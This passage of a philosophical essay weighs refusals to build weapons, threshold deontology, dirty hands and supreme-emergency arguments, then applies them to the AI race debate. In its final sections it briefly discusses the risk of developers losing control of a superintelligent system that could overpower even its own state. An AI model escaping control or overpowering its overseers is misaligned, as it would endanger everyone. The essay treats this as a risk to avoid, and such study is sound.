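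*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. This is a good reason for states to try nonviolence far more often than they do. But most of those campaigns opposed a government that needed its people's work and taxes, so the findings are little evidence of whether nonviolence would work against a government whose aim is extermination.

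A German atomic bomb might have made less difference to a nonviolent country than one would expect. Walzer observes that tyrants do not bomb their own cities, and that invaders do not bomb cities when they meet no armed opposition. If the British had been willing to let the Germans in, Hitler would have had little reason to destroy London. The danger would have come from the occupation. In Poland and the Soviet Union, the Germans were already murdering people by the million with guns and gas. A pacifist in 1942 could consistently say that the Allies did not need a bomb only if he was willing to accept the occupation it was meant to prevent.

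### Lise Meitner and Max Born

The best-known refusal came from Lise Meitner, the Austrian physicist who interpreted Hahn's uranium experiment with her nephew Otto Frisch. She had fled Berlin for Sweden in 1938 because of her Jewish origins. According to the National Park Service, she answered an invitation to join the Manhattan Project with "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The Park Service dates this to 1942, but her biographer Ruth Lewin Sime dates it to 1943, which fits better because the British were then choosing scientists to send to Los Alamos. Meitner was isolated and unhappy in Stockholm, and the move would have given her the company of Frisch and other old friends.

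Her answer is emphatic but gives no reason. Peace Magazine's *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* connects it with the First World War, when she X-rayed wounded soldiers and saw how many people the fighting maimed and killed. This is a plausible inference, but Sime's *Lise Meitner: A Life in Physics* (1996) quotes a wartime letter that complicates it. When Hahn had misgivings in 1915 about his work on poison gas, Meitner reassured him that somebody else would do it if he did not, and that any means of shortening the war was justified. By the time of the invitation she had evidently stopped believing this, at least about herself. None of her known statements shows whether she thought the Allies were wrong to build the bomb or only that she could not help them.

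People often name the German physicist Max Born beside her. His opposition to such work is well attested, but it is harder to point to an offer that he turned down. Born lost his post at Göttingen in 1933 and spent the war teaching in Edinburgh. According to *The End Of A Certain World*, a review in Logos of Nancy Greenspan's biography of him, he was a pacifist who had inherited a deep dislike of the military from his father. He had nevertheless done military research in the First World War, working on range-finding for the German artillery. Several of his former students and assistants, including Oppenheimer, Teller and Fuchs, went on to work on the bomb.

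In an essay in INTERS's *Physics in my Generation*, Born calls the motives of the bomb's makers "certainly above reproach", since some were drafted and others feared that Germany would be first. He instead criticises the leading physicists for what they did later, when they became advisers to governments, enjoyed their new influence, and for a time stopped thinking hard about the consequences of their work. He was much more scornful of the argument for the hydrogen bomb, which he summed up as the usual claim that if we do not do it, the other fellow will. When he won the Nobel Prize in 1954, he told his son that he would use the money to attack "the prostitution of science for war and destruction".

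Born's position resembles the personal kind of pacifism, or perhaps Russell's relative kind. He stayed out of the work but thought the danger from Germany excused those who took part. People therefore claim too much when they cite Meitner and Born as proof that scientists of the time knew the bomb was wrong. Their example does show that a physicist could stay out, even one with as much reason to fear Hitler as the refugees who went to Los Alamos.

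### An absolute no and a conditional no

C. P. Snow, a scientist turned novelist who had helped recruit physicists for the British government during the war, described these attitudes in *The New Men* (1954). Walzer quotes a passage from the novel in which atomic scientists discuss whether anyone should use the bomb. Some answer with "an absolute no" because they feel that if it killed hundreds of thousands of innocent people, science and civilisation would never be free from guilt again. Most give "a conditional no". They feel much the same horror, but would drop the bomb if there were no other way of saving the war against Hitler. Walzer says he has been defending this second view.

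Snow's characters have already been working on the bomb when they discuss using it. Absolute opposition to its use comes rather late from someone who has helped develop it, unless he joined the project only to deter Germany. Someone who was sure from the start that nobody should ever drop the bomb, and who doubted that his government would keep it only as a threat, had good reason to refuse to work on it, as Meitner did.

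Anyone who refuses conditionally has to keep checking whether the condition still holds, and few of the real scientists did. The war against Hitler was over by the summer of 1945, so anyone who had given the conditional answer should by then have been refusing unconditionally. An absolute refusal has the practical advantage that it doesn't have to be reconsidered when circumstances change.

Scientists in the American debate about the hydrogen bomb again gave both answers. Some refused to work on it. Galison and Bernstein show that by late 1949 Oppenheimer and Conant opposed building it even if the Soviet Union did. Fermi reluctantly concluded that the United States would have to develop it if the Soviets did, although the statement he wrote with the physicist Isidor Rabi sounds at least as absolute as Oppenheimer and Conant's position: it called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered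 in any light". None of these men was consistent over time. Oppenheimer and Fermi had recommended research on such a weapon in 1944, turned against it in late 1945, and supported it again before 1949.

Edward Teller, who never wavered in his support for the hydrogen bomb, wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that if such a bomb was possible, they could not prevent it, only delay it by some years. Anyone who refuses to build a weapon has to face this argument, because it suggests that refusing achieves almost nothing.

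### George and the keener chemist

The British philosopher Bernard Williams made the argument as strong as he could in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagines George, who has just taken a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. George's health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague is not keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. He wants George to take the job partly because he knows it will otherwise go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will push the research forward with much greater zeal.

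A utilitarian will tell George to accept the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive more slowly. Williams thinks George would be right to refuse. But he objects less to the utilitarian's answer than to how obvious the utilitarian finds it, as though there were nothing else to consider.

Like Anscombe, Williams thinks people are responsible for what they do in a way that they aren't for what they fail to prevent. Utilitarians have to deny this, and Williams calls their view negative responsibility. Under it, George has to give up a conviction he has built his life around whenever other people's plans make that the best option. His actions then depend on everybody's projects, his own included, and no longer come from what he believes. Williams describes this as an attack on George's integrity, in the literal sense of being a whole person.

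A utilitarian might try to allow for this by counting George's distress at the work as one of its bad consequences. Williams replies that this misunderstands the distress, which George feels because he thinks the work is wrong. If the utilitarian is right and it isn't wrong, his feelings are mere squeamishness, and he ought to try to get over them.

Critics call George's refusal self-indulgent. They say he keeps his conscience clear while his children go short and the victims of a future gas attack may die because the keener man got the job. Williams replied in *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976) that this depends on why a person refuses. Someone who turns down the job because he likes to see himself as a man of principle is self-indulgent, since his concern has moved from the victims to his own character. But if he refuses because of what these weapons do to people, he is not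 thinking about himself, and he shows integrity without being motivated by it. Generous people can be self-indulgent in the same way, if they give money in order to admire themselves giving it, but nobody concludes that generosity is a vice.

This is a good answer to the charge of vanity, but it does not show that refusing is right, because someone can care only about the victims and still be mistaken about how to help them. Williams did not think that integrity should always decide what to do. In a companion example, a traveller named Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks that Jim should probably do it, though he denies that this is obvious. So he would not have told every physicist in 1942 that the physicist's own convictions settled the matter.

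The older chemist's advice has a weakness too, because George will slow the research only if he does the job less well than the other man would. He would either take a salary for work he secretly hoped would fail or become good at it. The Manhattan Project offers little evidence that reluctant scientists restrain a weapons programme from inside. The Franck committee's members worked on the project until the bomb was nearly ready, and the government rejected their advice.

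George's situation also differs from that of a physicist who feared a Nazi bomb. Nobody is counting on George's laboratory to save them, whereas in 1942 many people thought the Allied project might be the only way to stop Hitler from winning. This makes the physicist's refusal look much worse. But if other scientists were ready to take his place, as they usually were, his refusal did not leave anyone at Hitler's mercy. Meitner stayed in Stockholm, and there is no sign that this delayed the bomb.

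Someone trying to persuade a reluctant physicist might have told him that the work would go ahead without him, or that people would die if he refused. These claims could hardly both be true. If the work would go ahead anyway, he could stay out without abandoning anybody, whatever he thought of the bomb. If people would die because he refused, he needed a better reason than his own unwillingness to take part.

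## Whether a moral prohibition can give way when the stakes are high enough

Refusing to work on a bomb is easiest to defend if the ban on killing the innocent has no exceptions. Many philosophers accept the ban but doubt that it holds whatever the consequences. *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (Johnson 2019) describes two cases. In one, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one and transplanting the organs. In the other, a man could save everyone between Washington and Boston from nuclear explosions, but only by killing an innocent bystander in whose body someone has hidden the detonator. Many people think the surgeon must not kill but the man may.

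Threshold deontology holds that moral prohibitions bind until the harm averted by breaking them passes some very high level. The American legal philosopher Michael Moore endorsed this view in a 1989 article on torture, and much of the later debate has been about whether he was justified in doing so.

### One more life

Let *h* be the harm an act does and *H* the harm it averts. Under a threshold rule, an otherwise forbidden act is permissible only if *H* is greater than *T*, where *T* is far above *h*. Someone who judges acts purely by their results sets *T* equal to *h*. An absolutist sets no *T*, because they believe no harm is great enough that averting it would justify the act.

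Suppose, with invented figures, that a raid on a German city would kill 50,000 civilians and that the threshold *T* is five million lives. The rule forbids the raid if it would stop Hitler from murdering exactly five million people, but allows it if it would stop him from murdering five million and one. One additional life therefore determines whether the raid is mass murder or a permissible act.

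The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* takes a stranger result from the legal philosopher Larry Alexander. A government that was one life short of the threshold could send an envoy into the threatened country. His life would then be at risk too, and the government could bomb the city to save him along with everyone else.

The figure of five million also looks arbitrary, since nothing seems to favour it over four million or six. Alexander attacks Moore's position in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). Ellis had already raised the problem of arbitrariness in *Deontology, Incommensurability and the Arbitrary* (1992), using a series of cases. In the first, terrorists threaten to kill one hostage unless someone commits a murder for them. In the second they threaten to kill two, and so on up to 400. A threshold deontologist thinks the murder is wrong at the start of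 the series and permissible by the end, but Ellis thinks nobody can give a reason for the change to come at one number rather than another.

Ellis contrasts the ban on murder with speed limits. A driver taking a heart patient to hospital may have a good excuse for speeding, and people can argue sensibly about how good it is, because the speed limit and the journey are both meant to save lives. But deontologists say murder is wrong in itself, whatever it leads to, so they seem to have no common measure for comparing that wrong with the deaths a murder would prevent.

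### Defending a threshold

The most popular reply is that the threshold is vague. Some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not, though no single hair makes the difference. Similarly, killing 50,000 people could be clearly wrong to save 60,000 and clearly permissible to save a hundred million, with no exact number at which it becomes permissible. Schoenfield (2016) argues in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* that if moral truths exist independently of what people think, then any vagueness in them belongs to morality itself and not to our language or our ignorance. In that case, there may be no exact threshold to find.

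Ellis had anticipated this reply. He accepts that the change might be gradual, but says that a vague range needs a justification as much as a precise number does. People can settle roughly where red becomes orange by agreeing about colours, but agreement can't settle a moral question, because a person has to be able to judge that her whole society is wrong.

So vagueness answers the objection about the extra life but only part of the objection about arbitrariness. Those who find exact boundaries plausible can answer the first objection another way. Andersson and Werkmäster (2026), in *Resilience and Sorites in the Normative Domain and Beyond*, argue that a sharp boundary is less surprising if verdicts become gradually less resilient as cases approach it. On this view, the permission to override the prohibition would be fragile in cases near the threshold.

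Another reply tries to explain where the threshold comes from. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) argues that the threshold is part of deontology rather than an addition to it, because the most stringent obligation always prevails. Ordinarily that is the duty not to kill, and in extreme cases it is the duty to prevent the disaster. This makes the theory more unified, but someone still has to determine how stringent each duty is.

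The threshold for overriding a prohibition can also rise with the harm done. If the harm averted must be more than a hundred times the harm done, a raid that kills 500 people must avert more than 50,000 deaths, and a bomb that kills 100,000 must avert more than ten million. In *Law, Economics, and Morality*, Zamir and Medina propose mathematical functions for deciding when an act may override a prohibition. A sliding scale explains why a bigger massacre needs a bigger disaster to justify it, but not why the ratio should be a hundred. It may also give the same verdicts as a theory that judges acts by their results but gives more weight to harm people cause than to harm they fail to prevent.

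Alexander objects to a threshold because, once it is reached, the victims become expendable resources. Johnson defends having one by arguing that respect for people includes acknowledging everyone a decision affects, and that someone who would let any number of them die has not really taken them into account. An absolutist could answer that their lives do affect what he does, since he will risk his own life and try every permitted means to save them. But if those means fail, another million deaths would make no difference to his decision, and Johnson is right to find that troubling.

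Arbitrariness is also less damaging than Ellis thinks, because most views about war share it. The rule of proportionality requires commanders to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, and nobody can say exactly how many deaths a given advantage justifies either. Few people conclude from this that a commander may kill any number of civilians to destroy one lorry.

### The threshold and the bomb

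The people deciding whether to build a bomb in 1942 did not know what it would prevent, so they had to weight both the lives it might save and the lives it might take by their probabilities. Suppose that 20 million people would die if only Hitler had a bomb, that there is a 25% chance of his getting one, and that there is a 40% chance that an Allied bomb would then be ready in time to prevent those deaths. The expected saving is two million lives. If the Allied bomb would kill 100,000 people and there is a 50% chance that somebody drops it, the expected toll is 50,000. A rule that requires saving a hundred lives for each life taken would forbid the project, because the expected saving would have to be at least five million.

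If the chance of a German bomb is 75%, the expected saving rises to six million lives and the rule permits the Allied project. The verdict therefore depends on how likely a German bomb was, which the Allies made surprisingly little effort to find out. Nagel would not accept expected figures, because he wanted the reasons for breaking the prohibition to be extremely certain. His standard is a better safeguard against frightened planners, but it would rule out nearly all weapons projects that begin years before the danger arrives.

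Philosophers also disagree about what is permitted once the harm passes the threshold. If only results matter from then on, a government may destroy a second city whenever doing so saves slightly more people than it kills. Its permission to kill would then extend far beyond the emergency that justified it.

A threshold could also count against refusing to take part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's freedom to pursue their own lives and commitments may give way when the consequences are bad enough. If millions of lives depended on one physicist, he might lose his right to refuse. Meitner was never in that position, because other physicists were available.

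### Doing wrong in order to do right

Threshold deontology concerns when an act becomes permissible, but leaves open whether anything is still wrong with it. In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. When he reaches the colony, he learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the capital, set to go off within a day. A captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician thinks torture is always wrong, but he orders the man tortured. Walzer thinks he should give the order, and that he is guilty of a moral crime for giving it.

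Walzer calls this the problem of "dirty hands", a phrase he takes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. He explains the apparent contradiction by saying that overriding a rule does not cancel it. Someone who justifies an act denies being at fault, while someone who offers an excuse admits it. Hamlet does both when he tells his mother he must be cruel only to be kind, because his kind purpose doesn't stop him from being cruel.

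Walzer also considers firing squads in which some rifles hold blanks, so that none of the men knows whether he has killed anyone. If the execution is just, the blanks spare the men some needless distress. But a man who seriously believes the prisoner is innocent, and takes part for some overriding reason, cannot take comfort in them. Similarly, each scientist at Los Alamos had contributed only a small part of the bomb, but that could not reassure anyone who thought using it was wrong.

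Walzer thinks a guilty leader has committed "a determinate crime" and must accept a determinate penalty before his hands can be clean again. He admires the Russian revolutionaries in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who expect to hang for the killing they commit. But he knows that nobody is likely to punish a successful government for a crime it commits on its people's behalf.

On this account, a physicist who built the bomb to stop Hitler might have done what he had to do and still be guilty. In October 1945 Oppenheimer told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. The following year the government gave him the Medal for Merit. For Walzer, a person has dirty hands only if the wrongful act was required. Walzer thinks no emergency required the bombing of Japan, so on his theory Oppenheimer could feel guilty but could not also claim to have been right.

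Walzer later narrowed the idea. One of his 1973 examples was a candidate who has to promise school building contracts to a dishonest local party boss to win an election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* points out that in *Just and Unjust Wars* and a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", Walzer lets leaders override the deepest moral rules only when catastrophe is near. In the essay he describes the danger as "communal death". The change matters for the bomb because the looser 1973 standard might have permitted a weapon that merely shortened the war.

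Walzer speaks of dirty hands when leaders kill innocent people intentionally. In *The supreme emergency of war*, Neu (2014) argues that this is too narrow, because if such dilemmas exist at all, leaders also face one when they can foresee killing innocent people as a side effect. By that reasoning, a physicist could not avoid dirty hands by hoping that the bomb would fall on an arsenal.

Primoratz doubts that the language of dirty hands adds anything. In a true dilemma, two duties are equally strong and nothing settles what to do. Walzer's politician does not face a true dilemma, because Walzer says which duty should prevail. Primoratz calls this an ordinary moral conflict, though a very serious one, in which a person does the right thing and regrets the harm it caused. This is clearer than Walzer's paradox, but regret seems too weak a word for what a government owes the families of people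 it has deliberately burned to death. By insisting on a crime and a penalty, Walzer at least recognises that the government owes them something.

### Terror as an excuse

Orend calls a supreme emergency a moral tragedy because every option is wrong. He thinks leaders who kill civilians in such an emergency have no justification but may have an excuse. His analogy is a man who escapes a murderer by using a bystander as a shield. At first we call him a selfish coward, but on reflection we may excuse him because he acted "like any animal filled with mortal terror" and hardly chose.

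Primoratz replies that governments do not decide to bomb cities in a state of animal terror. Committees discuss the option, compare it with others and keep minutes, and they would remove anyone who was that terrified. The British records show that the ministers and officers were perfectly able to think.

The reply is even stronger against a bomb project. A man may grab a bystander in a second of panic, but the Americans had years to think while they built uranium plants, and time to compare the towns on their target list. Orend's excuse might cover a frightened refugee who signed a letter in 1939, but it cannot cover a programme that continued for months after its leaders had good evidence that Germany had no bomb.

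### Which disasters count

Primoratz keeps the structure of Walzer's view but counts only two things as "moral disasters", the extermination of a people and its expulsion from its land. He has to explain why a people may do what the man with the human shield may not. His answer rests partly on scale and partly on Walzer's "Emergency Ethics", which describes a community as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, so that destroying it ends a way of life as well as many individual lives.

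On Primoratz's view, stopping the murder of the Jews could in principle have justified a bomb meant for German cities, but preserving Britain's independence could not. In practice, the bomb would have come too late for most of the victims. Germany had killed more than half of them by the end of 1942, when the Americans were only beginning to build their plants. Primoratz also demands strong evidence that killing civilians would work and that nothing else would, which the Allies lacked when they began work on the bomb. He could therefore more easily accept a bomb built to deter Hitler than one built to attack.

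The Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman, who published two papers on supreme emergencies in 2006, approaches them through the right of defence. On this kind of approach, the size of the disaster matters less than whether the people the defender would harm have lost their protection against attack. People under attack may use force against those who threaten them, but not normally against bystanders, however many lives are at stake. A defender could therefore bomb a German uranium plant, and perhaps the scientists in it, but would need a further argument to justify bombing a town or building a bomb to use on one.

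Coady and the philosopher Christopher Toner reject the exemption altogether. Coady first points to an inconsistency in Walzer's position. Walzer argued that terrorism against a totalitarian state is never justified because such states are immune to it, yet his one example of a justified attack on civilians is the bombing of Nazi Germany. If states may claim the exemption, Coady asks, why not insurgents, huge corporations on which many people's livelihoods depend, or individuals in desperate situations? The corporations are a weak example, since a company's bankruptcy is not comparable to the murder of a nation. Both rejections rule out building a bomb to destroy cities, but not research or building a bomb that nobody intends to use on civilians.

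Lund defends Walzer against critics who call him inconsistent for rejecting utilitarianism, realism and terrorism everywhere else but borrowing from all three in an emergency. Lund replies that Walzer never claimed that morality follows from a single principle. Someone who values both individual rights and the survival of political communities, and who doubts that abstract philosophy can settle urgent political questions, can expect those values to conflict. This is a fair account of Walzer, but a theory with several values and no formula leaves a frightened government considerable discretion. Lund's defence would permit no more bomb work than Walzer's own account does.

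Coleman (2015), in *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, denies that emergencies need special rules. People already accept that someone may sometimes violate the rights of strangers to prevent widespread violations of the rights of people he has a particular duty to protect, and Coleman treats supreme emergency as an important example. His account explains why Churchill might have put Londoners before Berliners, but it fits the atomic scientists less well, because many were refugees working for a foreign government.

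### Rawls against Rawls

Rawls allows free and decent societies in extreme danger an exemption from the ban on attacking civilians. *The Incompatibility of Rawls's Justice as Fairness and His Just War Approach* (Medina, 2024) argues that this exemption is inconsistent with Rawls's theory of justice, which he built on Immanuel Kant's principle that people must never treat others merely as means. The British killed the children of Hamburg, who had done nothing wrong, to put pressure on their government. Medina calls such attacks "emergency terrorism".

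Medina also uses one of Rawls's early examples against him. Rawls had imagined officials who secretly punish an innocent person whenever this benefits society, a practice he named "telishment" and rejected. Medina sees little difference between that and killing a few innocent people to save many. If he is right, a consistent Rawlsian would have to refuse to help build a bomb for use on cities, even in 1940.

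Rawls has a better reply than Medina allows. For him, treating people as ends means following principles they would accept without knowing their place in society. Someone who did not know whether she would live in Hamburg or Warsaw might accept a very narrow exemption, because it would make her less likely to be murdered. Medina objects that Kant's principle demands respect for people's actual humanity, not their hypothetical consent. Medina may be right about Kant, but the objection shows that Rawls departed from Kant, not that he contradicted himself. Rawls would still have to show that people in that position would trust governments to apply the exemption honestly.

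### "The very survival of a State"

Some rules of international law allow no exceptions, but the law on nuclear weapons has a possible exception that remains unresolved. In December 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion of 8 July 1996, the Court found that threatening or using them would generally break the law of war. But it could not decide whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake".

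The judges split seven to seven on this passage, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote to carry it. Three of the seven who voted against it thought the Court should have declared nuclear weapons unlawful in every case. Bedjaoui insisted that the Court had not left open the possibility of their lawful use. The opinion is not binding, and it does not say that an emergency makes nuclear attack lawful.

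The case the Court left open is wider than Walzer's in one respect, because it does not depend on how evil the enemy is. It also concerns the survival of a state, whereas Primoratz would ask about the survival of a people. It might have covered Britain in 1940, but not the United States in 1945. It would not have settled whether the scientists of 1942 could start work, because the Court was considering the threat and use of nuclear weapons. The judges agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and complete those negotiations, which resembles Walzer's demand that governments look for a way out of deterrence.

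### Bans that begin with development

Three treaties ban even the development of weapons of mass killing, with no exception for a state that faces destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons "in any circumstances". The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 ban development "under any circumstances".

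| Treaty | In force since | States bound | Notable states outside | Notice required to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Nearly 190, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France | Israel; Egypt has signed but not ratified | Three months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 193, including the same five | Egypt and North Korea; Israel has signed but not ratified | 90 days |
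| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2021 | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states and every member of NATO | Twelve months, extended if the state is then at war |

A ban on development fits Forge's argument that designs outlast the reasons for making them. It also doesn't require a government that already has a weapon to hold back when it believes it is about to be destroyed. But the ban has to allow some research. The biological and chemical treaties permit work on protection, and a laboratory that studies a germ to make a vaccine may learn much of what it would need for a weapon. The Soviet Union joined the biological treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, and the treaty had no inspectors to detect it.

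The bans are also less absolute than their wording suggests, because a member may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Again, the government that wants to be free of the rule decides whether there is an emergency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars all but five of its members from making nuclear weapons, has the same clause. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, saying its supreme interests were under threat, and tested a bomb in 2006.

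Leaving such a treaty at least requires a government to announce its emergency and give reasons. That requirement would have been awkward for the Allies, since Frisch and Peierls wanted secrecy to avoid alerting German scientists. The nuclear ban would have bound them more tightly than the other two treaties. A state that is at war when its twelve months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends, so a member that gave notice only after a Hitler attacked would have been bound for the whole war.

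## What would count as a comparable emergency in the AI race

No treaty bans the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the people building it say that if they do not, a worse government will have it first, a reason Frisch and Peierls would have recognised. Those who make the strongest versions of this race argument claim that the danger is as grave and as near as the one Britain faced in 1940.

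The physicists wanted a bomb to counter another bomb. AI developers mostly make general-purpose systems that write software and do research, and they do not plan to kill anyone. So an emergency in AI would have to excuse something other than attacks on civilians. Most critics think it would have to excuse the risk that developers will lose control of their own systems, with catastrophic results for everybody.

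### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument early and at length in Situational Awareness (2024). He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compared the effect to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with much better technology beat a large Iraqi army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. The coalition suffered 292 deaths and Iraq at least 20,000.

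Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors might find all of that country's missile submarines, and swarms of tiny drones might disable its other nuclear weapons before it could fire them. China was behind in 2024, but he expected it to catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American research. He concluded that "the free world's very survival will be at stake."

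He also thought a lead would make the work safer. A two-month lead would leave the Americans no time for caution, but with a two-year lead they could stop for six months at a critical point to make sure they could control what they had built.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, called in 2024 for an "entente" of democracies that would stay ahead in AI and use it to gain military superiority. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he explains that he fears a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship, and thinks the Chinese Communist Party has the clearest path to one. He imagines a country of 50 million people inside a data centre, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. If only one government had this, a war between it and any other would be like a war between humans and mice. But he does not assume that democracies can be trusted with such power. He ranks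 them second on his list of actors to worry about, and AI companies, including his own, fourth.

In January 2026 Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. In September he published a call to slow down. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, introduced a French translation of the call by asking whether Amodei had changed his doctrine. The leaders of OpenAI and other companies made their own commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who had spent the week posting about the need to win.

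When he made this call, Amodei still accepted the race argument and held that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls that claim "more asserted than demonstrated".

### Conquest or lost advantage

If Aschenbrenner's forecast is right, the danger is horrifying enough to meet Walzer's standard, because a government that could disarm every other government could conquer whomever it liked. Primoratz's standard is stricter. It requires that a people face extermination or expulsion from its land, and neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei predicts that China would do either to a foreign nation.

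However, Aschenbrenner's forecast raises a difficulty for Primoratz. Primoratz leaves enslavement out of his standard because an enslaved people may later be freed. Aschenbrenner thinks a dictator with superintelligence could remove nearly everything that has ended dictatorships. Robot soldiers would not mutiny, and machines could check every citizen for disloyalty. If so, the enslaved would never be freed, and Primoratz would have no good reason to leave enslavement out.

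Having the best AI models, though, is far from ruling the world forever. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, in the magazine Current Affairs, objects that "autocratic" describes how a government treats its own people, while other countries need to know whether it is aggressive. Amodei himself writes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from their government's use of AI.

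Advocates can reply that a government may become aggressive once it can win easily, and they point to China's threats against Taiwan. This is a fair reason for concern, but Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know what China's leaders intend. Churchill did not have to guess at Hitler's intentions in the summer of 1940, when Germany had just conquered most of western Europe.

Company policy papers tend to describe a milder danger. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) sets out two scenarios. In the one the company wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese hackers have broken into more infrastructure, cheap Chinese data centres have spread through poorer countries, and Beijing has more say over the rules for AI. Anthropic expects large-scale automated repression in this second scenario, but the United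 States still has slightly better models and has not been conquered.

Anthropic also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest for advantage, which is easier to believe than Aschenbrenner's forecast but much less like 1940, because a country that falls behind can try to catch up. To plead a supreme emergency, an advocate has to defend the stronger claim that whoever wins the race will be able to dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently.

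### How close the danger is

AI is improving very quickly. In January 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away. He cited an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person four hours. He also reported that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and so was already speeding up work on the next models. In April Anthropic gave selected partners a more advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that, with the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

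But powerful AI could arrive soon without China being the first or only country to have it. The race argument depends on the danger that China will be, and the evidence is against that. Training and running AI takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Anthropic cites an analysis finding that China's Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions on chips.

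Chinese models are closer than these figures suggest. Anthropic puts the American lead at several months at least, and says Chinese companies have kept up partly by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training their own models on the answers of American ones. Aschenbrenner feared that China would steal a finished American model. Theft alone would produce a tie, because China would have only what the Americans already had. China would take the lead only if it then moved faster, which Aschenbrenner thought it might do by taking less care.

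An advocate could say that the danger would be imminent if the Americans stopped, because China would then be ahead within a year or so. That is a strong argument against a long unilateral halt, but it does not show that the Americans have to go as fast as they can. With a hypothetical nine-month lead, they could spend three months on safety and still be six months ahead. Both Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe a lead as time that the leader can spend on safety, so a company that cites the race to justify its work but never uses any of its lead this way is using the argument for some other purpose.

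The AI race poses a milder form of the timing problem that the atomic scientists faced. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the United States had to assume it would face an all-out Chinese effort. Groves had made the same kind of assumption about Germany. Under that assumption, ignorance about a rival is always a reason to hurry. But Groves was guessing about secret laboratories, while Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to test, and outsiders can estimate their supply of chips. Anyone who claims an emergency today can check how far ahead the rival is, and should keep checking, which few of the atomic scientists did.

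### If racing is dangerous for the reasons that make it tempting

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise the race argument while accepting its two main assumptions for the sake of argument. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would be extremely dangerous if both assumptions were true, for reasons that would apply one after another.

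The first danger is war. If an American superintelligence could make China's nuclear deterrent useless, a Chinese government that cared about survival would have good reason to attack the data centres before the Americans finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman think the Americans could avoid this risk only if China did not know what superintelligence could do, if they could hide the project, or if China thought it might win. But if China did not know that, there would be no race. A project that needs vast data centres would be very hard to hide. And if China thought it might win, the race would be close, and the Americans would have no time for safety.

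If the project survived, its builders might lose control of the system they built. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they point out that a system able to defeat every army could defeat the army of the country that built it. They add that only a very sudden jump in ability could give one state a decisive advantage, because rivals would keep pace with gradual progress or interfere with it. A sudden jump would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system.

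Even if the builders kept control, a few officials or executives would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country. The project would have developed quickly and in secret, without public consent. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy, which the race was meant to protect, would survive this.

The argument is strong against Aschenbrenner, who accepts much of it. He expects "tremendous" incentives for each side to strike first, and says a tight race would bring the world to the edge of self-destruction. He thinks a large lead is the best way out. But a large lead would frighten China into attacking, unless the Americans could persuade it that they would not use their advantage. He would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. By then the United States would no longer need China's agreement, and China would have only the American government's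 word to rely on.

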